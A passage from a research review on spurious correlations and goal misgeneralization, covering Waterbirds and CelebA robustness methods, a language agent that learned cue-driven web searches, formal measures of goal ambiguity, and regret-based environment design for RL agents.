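A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps predict the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what makes the label correct. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a standard test called Waterbirds, a dataset of images of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. A classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In training, 95 percent of the waterbirds appear against water and 95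 percent of the landbirds against land.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The bird and background don't match in 240 of the 4,795 training images (5 percent), which make up the minority groups. This share corresponds to α, and the background to the proxy goal.

Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the one of the four groups where it is lowest. It corresponds roughly to an agent's return on distinguishing levels, although that return is an average over all such levels. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues got an average accuracy of 97.3 percent but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0 percent. Average accuracy can stay high because waterbirds on land make up so little of the data that a classifier could get all of them wrong and lose only 1.2 points.

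Waterbirds on land are also difficult because about 77 percent of the training images show landbirds, which makes "landbird" a good guess whatever the background. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* treats this majority as a separate shortcut. For a waterbird on land, the background and the majority both lead to the wrong answer, "landbird".

### The same 5 percent, with very different results

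Even when the data stay the same, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds depends heavily on how long the network trains and how strongly large weights are penalized. In the 2019 experiments, a network that trained for one pass through the data, about 38 updates, had a worst-group accuracy of 6.7 percent. After 300 passes it reached 60.0 percent. A strong penalty on large weights lowered that to 21.3 percent. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tuned standard training more carefully and got 74.9 percent.

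The low scores after one pass fit the argument, drawn from Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem, that a proxy can survive as long as the error it causes in training is smaller than the remaining training error. After one pass, the network still got about 14 percent of its training images wrong, and those errors could include the entire 5 percent minority.

The 60.0 percent result needs another explanation, because by then the network classified every training image correctly. It had processed each of the 240 minority images 300 times and learned the right answer for each one, but it had not learned to ignore the background in new images. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this kind of memorization to a small set of neurons that strongly affect training accuracy on minority examples but hardly affect it on majority examples. In *Reproducibility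 study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), networks often fitted the minority groups perfectly in training, but worst-group accuracy on test images could still be close to zero.

### Why larger models can do worse

A larger model can memorize more of its training data. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained models of different sizes on Waterbirds, synthetic data and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The CelebA task is to recognize blond hair, and gender is a misleading feature because blond men make up less than 1 percent of the training images.

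When each group had the same total weight in training, small models did much better than large ones. Without this weighting, models of every size did badly, with worst-group errors of about 44 percent on Waterbirds and over 50 percent on CelebA.

| Data | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, large models with no training errors |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
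| Synthetic | 28.5% | about 55% |

Average error fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at average error would have chosen a large model. The CelebA models were full image networks, but for Waterbirds the researchers trained only a simple classifier on the output of a fixed network and varied the number of features it received.

The synthetic data let the researchers vary the causes separately. Each of the 3,000 examples had 100 noisy numbers that carried the label and 100 that carried the misleading attribute. At first, the attribute agreed with the label in 90 percent of examples. When the researchers balanced the groups, large models no longer did worse than small ones. Large models did worse only if the majority group was big enough and the numbers carrying the attribute were no noisier than those carrying the label.

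Sagawa and colleagues explain this by counting the examples a model has to memorize. In the synthetic data, the true numbers have a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the label, and a variance of 100. The average of 100 such numbers has a variance of 1, so its sign is wrong about 16 percent of the time. A model that relies on the true feature must therefore memorize about 480 of the 3,000 examples. The misleading numbers have a variance of only 1, so their average almost always reveals the attribute. A model that relies on them has to memorize only the 300 minority examples.

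By this count, the true feature becomes the better choice once the minority share exceeds roughly 16 percent. This is only a rough guide, since a real model can combine the two features.

The researchers prove a version of the argument for linear models. When such a model can fit every example, training settles on the solution with the smallest weights. Memorizing an example requires extra weight on the noise peculiar to it, so the squared size of the weights, ‖w‖², grows with the number of memorized examples:

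‖w‖² ≤ a + b·n_min for the best model that uses the misleading feature,

‖w‖² ≥ c·n for any model that uses only the true feature.

Here n_min is the number of minority examples, n is the total number of examples, and a, b and c are positive constants for a given amount of noise. If n_min is a small enough fraction of n, the model relies on the misleading feature. The theorem covers the extreme case where at most one example in 2,001 belongs to the minority. In that case, a large enough model misclassifies at least two-thirds of the group it does worst on.

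This mechanism can't be the main reason agents pursue corners and dishes. It depends on the true feature being noisy, whereas the cheese always brings the reward, so an agent that pursues cheese has no exceptions to memorize. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a network might instead avoid the true feature because it is more complex. That explanation is closer to the agents' situation, and to Lovering and colleagues' finding that harder features need more counterexamples.

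### Raising the minority's weight

Several training methods increase the influence of minority examples without adding any. The table gives their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The figures come from several studies that tuned their networks differently, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Group labels needed | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 74.9% |
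| Reweighting | training and validation data | 88.0% |
| Subsampling | training and validation data | 89.1% |
| Group-robust optimization | training and validation data | 91.4% |
| Upweighting misclassified examples | validation data | 86.7% |
| Retraining the last layer | validation data | 92.9% |

Reweighting divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data. A waterbird on land then counts 62 times as much as a landbird on land, and the two minority groups together have half the total weight. Reweighting works only if something stops the network from fitting every example. A linear model that fits every example ends at the same solution whatever the weights.

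Reweighting can also fail on text. In MultiNLI, a classifier decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign that it does. In 2019 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 64.8 percent with reweighting, slightly below the 66.4 percent from standard training.

Subsampling discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. For Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. It removes 128 of the landbirds on water, so the network sees fewer counterexamples, yet worst-group accuracy rises. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues found that a large network trained on 3.4 percent of the images had a worst-group error of only 15.1 percent. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) confirmed in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that simple balancing is competitive with more elaborate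 methods.

For these classifiers, then, the share of counterexamples mattered more than their number. The agent experiments left that question open.

Group-robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. It does this by raising a group's weight while that group's loss is high. On CelebA, when the network fitted all its training images, worst-group accuracy was 41.1 percent with or without group DRO. With a strong penalty on large network weights, it was 86.7 percent with group DRO and 37.8 percent with standard training. The group labels don't have to be perfect, since group DRO still reached 78.9 percent when Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes.

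Upweighting misclassified examples avoids the need to label the training data. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) first trains a network briefly and lists the training examples it gets wrong, then trains a second network that sees those examples more often. On Waterbirds, the list included 87.5 percent of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19.1 percent of the list but only 1.2 percent of the training data. A newer variant, *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), flagged about twice as many images as the minority groups contain, but still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3 to 80.8 percent in a single run. Methods that select high-regret levels for agents use a similar idea.

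Someone still has to know what the misleading feature is. Liu and colleagues used group labels on validation images to choose the length of the first training stage and the extra weight. Choosing them by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7 to 62.5 percent. Their method can work with few labels, though. It still reached 86.9 percent with 119 labelled validation images, but 76.0 percent with half as many.

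### Features that a network learns but doesn't use

The last method in the table changes only the final layer of the network, which combines features from earlier layers into a decision. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the standard way, discarded its last layer and fitted a new one to a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. The strong results suggest that the network had already learned to recognize the birds but gave the background too much weight.

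They tested this by training networks on three versions of Waterbirds and then showing them birds on a plain grey background.

| Images with mismatched backgrounds in training | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 5% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 0% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without mismatched backgrounds could recognize birds once the background was removed. But this ability may have come from earlier training, because all three networks had first learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images.

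Other experiments started from untrained networks. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was easy to learn but misleading, and the bottom half showed a harder object that determined the label. When the halves always agreed in training, worst-group accuracy was 0 percent. A simple classifier could still identify the bottom object from the network's features if it was a digit or a piece of clothing, but had more trouble telling cars from trucks. When the halves disagreed in just 1 percent of training images, the classifier could identify all three kinds of object almost as well as a network trained without the misleading half.

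Counterexamples can therefore help a network learn a feature, use it, or both, and using it may take more counterexamples than learning it. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) attributes most of group DRO's advantage to better weights in the last layer, not to better features. But a new last layer can't fix everything because, according to the theory in *Freeze then Train* (2022), standard training learns the true feature well only if that feature is much less noisy than the misleading one.

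The maze agents may have had a similar problem. Mini and colleagues' network tracked the cheese in eleven channels but often went to the corner anyway. To test this, one could freeze the image-processing layers of such an agent and retrain only the layers that choose actions, using a few distinguishing levels. If the agent then went to the cheese wherever it was placed, that would show that it could already detect the cheese but that its original training had not taught it to use that information.

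### Thresholds or smooth curves?

Recent studies that vary the strength of a spurious correlation report both. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) trained an image classifier with a planted cue, then measured its accuracy on clean images from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten kinds of object.

| Correlation between cue and label | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.2% |
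| 0.8 | 74.8% |
| 0.95 | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 10.2% |

Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers accuracy by only 3.4 points. Raising it from 0.95 to 1 lowers accuracy by 48 points, to the level of random guessing. Four correlation levels are too few to show whether the curve drops steeply or has a threshold above 0.95. At a correlation of 0.95, the networks did best with an intermediate amount of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks a network's weights during training.

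Theoretical models more often have sharp transitions. The model in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) switches to the shortcut when the shortcut's average correlation with the label in training exceeds a fixed value. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a simple spurious feature dominates a more complex true one when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible. Training time can make such transitions less sharp. In *Complexity Matters* (2024), networks gradually relied less on a weakly correlated spurious feature as they learned the true one, but kept relying on a strongly correlated one after long training.

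The sweeps on large pretrained models are too coarse to locate a threshold at a small share of counterexamples. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, one with 11 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. It varied the share of training questions with a misleading cue from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 20 points, so it could not locate a threshold at 1 or 10 percent. As the share rose, the models did better on questions with kinds of misleading cue they had not trained on, but worse on ordinary questions.

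*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compared only two levels, with spurious correlations in 10 and 90 percent of the training data. On one instruction-following task, the average accuracy of three Llama models trained on pairs of better and worse answers fell from 40.1 percent at the lower level to 37.1 percent at the higher. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) trained language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters to recall facts about people and to indicate when a person was unfamiliar. Stronger correlations made the models worse at both.

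More counterexamples don't help if their labels are unreliable. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studied strong models that learned from the labels of weaker ones. A larger share of minority-group examples increased the strong model's improvement over its teacher when the teacher had trained on balanced groups, but reduced it when the teacher had learned the spurious correlation, probably because the teacher mislabelled many of the added examples.

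### A language agent with a threshold

The clearest threshold comes from reinforcement learning. *Spurious Tool Use* trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, on 500 factual and 500 mathematics questions and varied how reliably a pair of answer tags appeared with the factual ones. It then measured how much the tags increased web searches on mathematics questions, such as those in DeepMath and GSM8K.

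| Tagged training questions that went with web search | Extra searches, DeepMath (percentage points) | Extra searches, GSM8K (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The habit almost disappeared between the 80 and 70 percent settings. If about 500 questions had tags in each run, counterexamples made up 10 percent of all training questions at the 80 percent setting and 15 percent at the 70 percent setting. This range is close to the 10 percent the mouse needed in Cheese in the Corner. But each row comes from one training run with one cue, so another run could give a different threshold.

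Training was also short, at 30 updates with 64 questions each. At the 80 percent setting, the agent would have seen the counterexample questions fewer than 200 times, with eight attempts each time. More training might have lowered the share it needed.

A needless search may reduce the agent's reward only slightly, because the agent can ignore the results and still answer correctly. The tags lowered accuracy on DeepMath by 3.6 points before training and by 8.6 points after training with perfectly correlated tags. If the extra searches caused the whole 5-point increase, following the cue reduced the average reward on tagged mathematics questions by about 0.05 out of 1. Many of these counterexamples would hardly count as distinguishing under the definition used for the mazes.

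The researchers then subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. The penalty removed almost all the extra searches, even though no mathematics question in that training run had tags, so the agent saw no direct counterexamples. It may have made the agent more reluctant to search in general.

The agent's skill mattered too. When the researchers added programming cues to the mathematics questions, the agent did not learn to run Python code whenever it saw them. Nor did it learn to do so when the tags on those questions suggested searching. Its accuracy on mathematics barely improved in training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 percent. This fits Langosco and colleagues' condition that an agent needs robust skills before it can misgeneralize a goal.

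### Where the parallel breaks down

A classifier receives the correct label for every example, even when its guess is wrong. An agent learns only from the results of its own actions, so a mouse that heads for the corner has to find the moved cheese by luck.

A single choice between two actions shows how much this can matter. Let p be the probability of the right action. Training with labels raises the score of that action in proportion to

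1 − p.

With a reward of 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, basic reinforcement learning raises it on average in proportion to

p(1 − p),

because the agent gets the reward only when it happens to choose correctly. At p = 0.5, the second push is half as strong as the first. At p = 0.01, it is 100 times weaker. A confident mistake makes a counterexample more informative for a classifier but less informative for an agent.

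This limits what reweighting could do for agents. Even if a counterexample counted 62 times as much, as it does for waterbirds on land, the push at p = 0.01 would be 0.61, still below the 0.99 that a classifier gets from one unweighted example. If the mouse never reaches the cheese, it gets no reward, whatever the weight. Subsampling has a drawback for agents as well, because the ordinary levels it removes also teach them to move around and avoid obstacles.

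An agent with an unlimited supply of levels never sees the same maze twice, so it can't memorize the right route for each distinguishing level. A high return on those levels in training therefore means that it can handle new ones of the same kind. The Waterbirds network, by contrast, trained on a fixed set of images that it could memorize. It made no training errors but still misclassified 40 percent of its worst group in testing.

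Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents fall between these cases, because they returned to the same levels many times. They could have memorized where some of the randomized coins were, but wrong-goal failures fell sharply in new levels too. No experiment appears to have varied both an agent's network size and α, so it is unknown whether larger networks would need more counterexamples when agents can revisit the same levels.

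## Can the goal ambiguity of a training distribution be measured?

Goal ambiguity can be partly measured. Several measures show whether training data can separate two goals, and some show how much reward is at stake, but nobody appears to have demonstrated that any of them predicts how often trained agents end up with the wrong goal.

The simplest measure of goal ambiguity is the distinguishing fraction, α. Researchers can calculate it only for a proxy goal that someone has already thought of. It also gives equal weight to a level where pursuing the proxy loses the whole reward and one where it only wastes a few steps. It is easy to confuse with the share of levels in which the goal's position is random.

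### How often the proxy fails in CoinRun

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the CoinRun experiment with 2 percent randomized coins as training at α = 2 percent. This is about right under their definition, but it ignores the coins that an agent hits by accident. The agent in *CoinRun* that had never trained on moved coins still got 59.13 percent of them. With 2 percent randomization, an agent like this would fail in only

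0.02 × (1 − 0.5913) ≈ 0.008,

or 0.8 percent, of the training levels. One could call this the effective fraction, since the other randomized levels don't penalize the agent for running right.

The calculation combines figures from two studies. Both used 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps, but *CoinRun* notes that its score is quite different from the one in Langosco and colleagues' chart, which had a different baseline.

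Some failures are deaths, which can also happen to an agent that wants the coin. The same researchers trained another agent to seek coins, using a reward function it had inferred, and it still missed 28.30 percent of them. If no agent could do better, the wrong goal would account for only 12.57 percentage points of the failures, and the effective fraction would be about 0.25 percent. That is probably too low, because the coin-seeking agent had only 100,000 steps of this extra training.

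In Cheese in the Corner, a randomly placed piece of cheese lies on the mouse's route to the corner about one time in ten, so the effective fraction at α = 10 percent is about 9 percent. This is 11 times the effective fraction in CoinRun, although the share of randomized levels is only five times as large. The proxy failed much less often in CoinRun, so CoinRun was much more ambiguous by this measure. Yet its agents mostly learned the intended goal, perhaps because accidental successes helped them learn that coins bring the reward.

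### How much reward the proxy loses

Another measure of ambiguity is αΔ, the average return that an optimal policy for the proxy loses in training. As before, Δ is that policy's average regret on distinguishing levels. The smaller the loss, the more ambiguous the distribution. Unlike α, αΔ depends on how much return each failure loses as well as how often failures occur, so it distinguishes hoarding keys, which may only delay the reward, from ignoring the cheese, which forfeits it.

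Calculating the loss requires a named proxy, the intended reward function, a sample of training levels, and the best policy for each goal. A graph search can find these policies in a small maze. In CoinRun, someone would have to train a second agent on the proxy and treat its policy as a good approximation of the best one.

A proxy can also have many optimal policies. After reaching the corner, one mouse may stand still while another wanders and finds the cheese. Both policies are optimal for reaching the corner, but they lose different amounts of reward, so the measure gives a range instead of a single number.

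### Which goals fit the training data?

A developer may not know which proxy to worry about, but can start from the agent's behaviour in training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines a training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action is the best one in every state it visited during training. For a CoinRun agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end. Finding the set requires a list of states, the effects of each action, the discount factor and the agent's actions.

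The set of goals consistent with training is usually enormous, since the rewards of states that the agent never visited can often take any value. Krakovna and Kramar make the simplifying assumption that training picks a goal from this set uniformly at random. Brown and Young's maze agents tended to follow shape rather than colour, although their training never separated the two, so they don't fit this assumption well.

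Many reward functions in the set also express the same goal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies this problem for an observer who tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Representational unidentifiability arises because reward functions with different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and a reward that is equal everywhere fits any behaviour. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two different goals both make the observed behaviour optimal. Langosco and colleagues link goal misgeneralization to experimental unidentifiability, because an agent may not encounter the situations that distinguish two goals until after training.

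Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general definition of ambiguity. Let f be a function that turns a reward function into something observable, such as the set of best policies in the training levels. The ambiguity of f is a partition of all reward functions into groups, where R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group exactly when

f(R₁) = f(R₂).

Two goals in the same group remain indistinguishable however much data f generates. Using the definition doesn't require naming a proxy, but it does require specifying f, the states, the actions and, for most choices of f, the transitions and the discount factor.

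Skalse and Abate also prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by a positive scale factor, by moving reward between possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward, or by potential shaping. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. This can change almost every reward without changing the goal. A rough example is a bonus that the mouse gets for approaching the cheese and loses if it backs away.

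However, partitions can't always be ranked the way numbers can. Two training distributions may each separate some goals that the other leaves together, in which case neither is more ambiguous overall.

For a theorem about the limits of training, Friedl and colleagues use a yes-or-no test of whether an environment is ambiguous between two goals. It is ambiguous if both goals have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. Using the test therefore requires naming the second goal and finding the optimal policies for both.

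This test can give an odd result. Suppose walls in one training maze cut off the cheese but not the corner. No policy can get the cheese, so every policy is optimal for that goal, but only some are optimal for reaching the corner. Because the two sets of optimal policies differ, the environment isn't ambiguous by this definition, even though that maze gives the mouse no reason to stop going to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition of a non-distinguishing level avoids this problem by requiring only that every optimal policy for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal.

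### How many goals remain, and how different are they?

To turn a set of goals into a number, Amin and Singh use a prior μ, a probability distribution over reward functions. They measure the probability that a reward function R drawn from the prior belongs to K, the set of reward functions that fit all the observed behaviour:

Vol(K) = P(R ∈ K), with R drawn from μ.

The calculation requires the transitions and either the agent's policy or sample paths in each environment. The answer also depends heavily on the prior.

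In Amin and Singh's tests on 10 by 10 grids, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best method that used a single maze was off by more than 5 on average on the square it estimated worst. Watching the agent in several mazes with different walls can distinguish goals that can't be told apart in a single maze.

A posterior distribution assigns probabilities to the remaining goals instead of counting them. Langosco and colleagues write it as

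η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R),

where η(R) is the prior probability of goal R and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent seeking R takes path τ. They propose it for inferring a trained agent's goal. But one could also apply it to paths that are optimal in training and see how many goals remain plausible. If two goals are equally likely, the posterior has an entropy of 1 bit, and if only one is possible, the entropy is 0. Besides the paths, this requires a prior and a model of how agents with each goal behave.

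How much the remaining goals differ is a separate matter. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, review and extend methods for measuring the distance between two reward functions. EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, first removes potential shaping and then calculates

√((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between the adjusted rewards. It requires both reward functions, the discount factor and a distribution over states and actions. STARC metrics also remove the effect of moving reward between possible outcomes, and they depend on the environment's transitions. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst regret that can result from optimizing one goal instead of the other.

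The STARC distance between "get the cheese" and "go to the corner" over all possible mazes is above zero whatever the training data, but over the training mazes alone it is zero if the cheese is always in the corner. A developer could compare the two distances to find goals that agree in training but diverge later. However, a STARC distance gives rare and common mazes the same weight unless its norm weights states by how often they occur.

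### A nine-square example

For example, suppose the mouse starts in the bottom left corner of a 3 by 3 grid without inner walls. It has four steps to reach the cheese, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. In ordinary levels the cheese is in the top left corner, two steps up. In distinguishing levels it is in the bottom right corner, two steps to the right. The two candidate goals are to reach the cheese and to reach the top left corner.

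The best return is 0.9 in both kinds of level. In a distinguishing level, a mouse seeking the top left corner goes up twice and then has two steps remaining, but the cheese is four steps away. The mouse earns nothing, so its regret is 0.9.

| Measure | α = 0 | α = 1% | α = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return lost by the proxy in training | 0 | 0.009 | 0.45 |
| Number of the two goals that fit optimal behaviour | 2 | 1 | 1 |
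| Same optimal policies for both goals? | yes | no | no |
| Posterior probability of the corner goal, given enough data | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Unweighted distance between the goals | 0 | above 0 | same as at 1% |

When α increases from 1 to 50 percent, the lost return is the only other measure that changes. The rest depend on whether the training data can separate the goals, not on how often it does.

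### One episode is enough for an ideal learner

Suppose that a Bayesian learner starts by giving each of the two goals a probability of one half. Ordinary episodes don't change these probabilities, because both goals predict a reward in the top left corner. In the first distinguishing episode, the mouse goes to that corner and receives nothing. This outcome was certain if the goal is the cheese and impossible if it is the corner, so the probability of the cheese becomes

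(1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The result would be the same even if the learner had started with odds of a million to one in favour of the corner. The mouse's failure doesn't change it either. PPO, by contrast, learns little from an episode without a reward.

The ideal learner needs only one distinguishing episode. The probability of at least one occurring in N episodes is 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ. At α = 0.00001, the lowest nonzero share that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, this probability reaches 95 percent after about 300,000 episodes. Their cheese runs lasted at least 1.56 million episodes, which would have included about 16 distinguishing ones. The data were therefore almost certain to separate the two goals at every nonzero share. Yet in Cheese in the Corner, standard training still failed with at least 15,600 distinguishing episodes.

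Noise and more possible goals make the ideal learner's task harder, but not nearly enough to close this gap. If a tenth of distinguishing episodes were misleading, each accurate one would still multiply the odds in favour of the cheese by nine. Seven accurate episodes in a row would outweigh prior odds of a million to one against it.

Amin and Singh describe an algorithm for estimating an unknown reward in every state when the observer can freely redesign the environment. Two binary searches find the most and least rewarding states, and a third estimates the rewards of all the others at once. With 121 states and a tolerance of 0.01, each search takes about 7 environments, for a total of about 21.

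Networks therefore need thousands of distinguishing episodes because of optimization and inductive bias, not because the data has too little information. Measures of the data alone leave out both factors. For example, they would have missed the effect of the extra dish channels, because those channels left the levels, the rewards and α unchanged.

### Taking the network into account

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) analyses a different Bayesian learner, which assigns probabilities to the possible weights of a neural network. Regret makes a policy less probable but doesn't rule it out. In the simplest case, an episode with regret g multiplies the policy's probability by e⁻ᵍ before rescaling. Simpler policies have an advantage because a larger range of weights nearly matches their performance. The local learning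 coefficient, λ, measures this kind of complexity and is lower for simpler policies.

Suppose that one policy is simpler and another has less regret. The learner favours the simpler policy until it has seen about n\* episodes, where

n\* / log n\* = δλ / δG.

Here δλ is the difference in complexity and δG is the difference in average regret. If the simpler policy pursues the proxy and the other makes no mistakes, δG is the proxy's loss in training, αΔ. The number of distinguishing episodes before the switch is then

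αn\* = (δλ/Δ) log n\*.

To put numbers on this, take Δ = 0.9 from the nine-square grid and an invented δλ of 30.

| α | Episodes before the switch | Distinguishing episodes among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,600 | 260 |
| 1% | 35,000 | 350 |
| 0.1% | 433,000 | 430 |

This learner needs hundreds of distinguishing episodes instead of one. The number rises only slowly as α falls, so if real training worked this way, the count of distinguishing episodes would matter much more than their share of all episodes.

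Elliott and colleagues looked for such transitions in a version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. They trained the agents with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. In one example, the cheese was in the corner in about a third of episodes and at a random position in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply and the estimated λ rose at each transition, as the theory predicts.

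These experiments tested the theory's qualitative predictions, not the value of n\*. Elliott and colleagues also say that the exact relation between their ideal learner and ordinary training is still an open problem. Researchers estimate λ from trained networks, so a developer could not use it to judge a dataset before training.

### Checking a measure against trained agents

No published study appears to have compared any of these formal measures with rates of goal misgeneralization across a range of environments. For the distance measures, Skalse and colleagues came closest, comparing 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC metric. But they calculated regret from optimal policies, so the test did not involve a network that could learn the wrong goal.

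There is better evidence that researchers can predict goals from salience. Brown and Young's model, fitted only to agents trained in a single stage, also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. For classifiers, Lovering and colleagues' measure of relative feature difficulty correlated with the rate of counterexamples a network needed.

A proper check for agents would first need a definition of failure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires both goal-directed behaviour and "low reward", but that they formally define only the goal-directed behaviour. Failure could mean, for example, earning less than half the return of an agent trained at α = 1, with deaths and stuck agents counted separately.

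The experimenters would then calculate each measure before training, train several agents at each of several values of α, and fit the relation between the measure and the failure rate in some environments. They would test how well this relation predicts failures in the remaining environments, and whether it predicts them better than α alone. Some pairs of runs should use the same levels but present them to the network differently, as in the dish experiment. The difference in failure rate within each pair would show how much a measure of the data can't explain.

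With 20 environments, five values of α and five runs per setting, this would take 500 runs. Most of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' runs took 40 minutes each, and at that speed eight A100 processors could finish in under two days. Building 20 environments with known proxies would probably take much longer.

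## Can training find the rare distinguishing levels by itself?

Training can find rare distinguishing levels by itself if they occasionally appear and the reward in them is correct. An agent that pursues the proxy has high regret in these levels and little or none in the others. A program that chooses training levels by regret will therefore select distinguishing levels more often, even if nobody has specified the proxy.

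This approach is regret-based unsupervised environment design, which Dennis and colleagues proposed in 2020. An adversary program searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, while the agent learns to reduce its regret. If a mouse goes to the corner and ignores the cheese, the adversary's best choice is a maze with the cheese somewhere else. Once the mouse learns to go to the cheese there, its regret falls and other mazes become better choices. Researchers developed the method to teach skills that carry over to new levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether it also prevents goal misgeneralization.

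### A guarantee that does not depend on α

Let G(π; Λ) be the average regret of a policy π on levels drawn from a mix Λ. The minimax expected regret objective is to find the policy whose regret is lowest on the mix that is worst for it. A policy π meets this objective to within ε if

max over Λ of G(π; Λ) ≤ min over π′ of [max over Λ of G(π′; Λ)] + ε.

Theorem 2 states that on any new mix of levels, every such policy earns an average return within ε of the best possible.

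The proof is short. The agent sees the whole level, so a single policy π\* can be optimal in every level at once. Its regret is zero on every mix, which makes the minimum on the right-hand side zero. The condition then becomes

max over Λ of G(π; Λ) ≤ ε.

Any mix Λ′ that the agent meets after training is one of the mixes in this maximum, so G(π; Λ′) ≤ ε. Because π\* earns the best possible return in every level, the average regret of π equals the gap between the two average returns:

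V(π\*; Λ′) − V(π; Λ′) = G(π; Λ′) ≤ ε.

The distinguishing fraction α does not appear in this argument. In the earlier example, a corner-seeking mouse lost 0.85 in distinguishing levels but only 0.0085 on average in training. The minimax objective penalizes it for the full 0.85.

But the same ε is much harder to reach under this objective. A mix can consist of a single level, so the policy must come within ε of the best return in every maze. The theorem applies only if training finds such a policy, and real training may not find one.

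Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train the agent in distinguishing levels once the adversary has identified them, and that the reward in those levels is correct. If a faulty reward function also rewarded the mouse for reaching an empty corner, the mouse's regret in distinguishing levels would be low and the adversary would pass over them.

If the adversary falls short of the highest possible regret by up to δ, the bound only weakens to ε + δ. Partial observability is a bigger problem. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two identical doors and the mouse has time to open only one. It must lose half the reward on average. A policy that also loses 0.4 in mazes where the cheese is in plain sight can still be optimal under the minimax objective, because its worst case is no worse. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment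 Design*, point out that learning then stagnates because the adversary keeps choosing levels where regret cannot fall any further, and they propose a refined objective to address this.

### Keeping the levels with the most regret

The simpler method Abdel Sadek and colleagues use is robust prioritized level replay, from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021). Its adversary is a buffer that stores up to 4,096 levels. Training switches at random between two kinds of round.

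In a generating round, the program draws new levels from the usual mix, in which a share α are distinguishing levels. The agent plays them, but PPO does not update its network. The program estimates the agent's regret in each level and keeps the levels with the highest estimates in the buffer, discarding others to make room.

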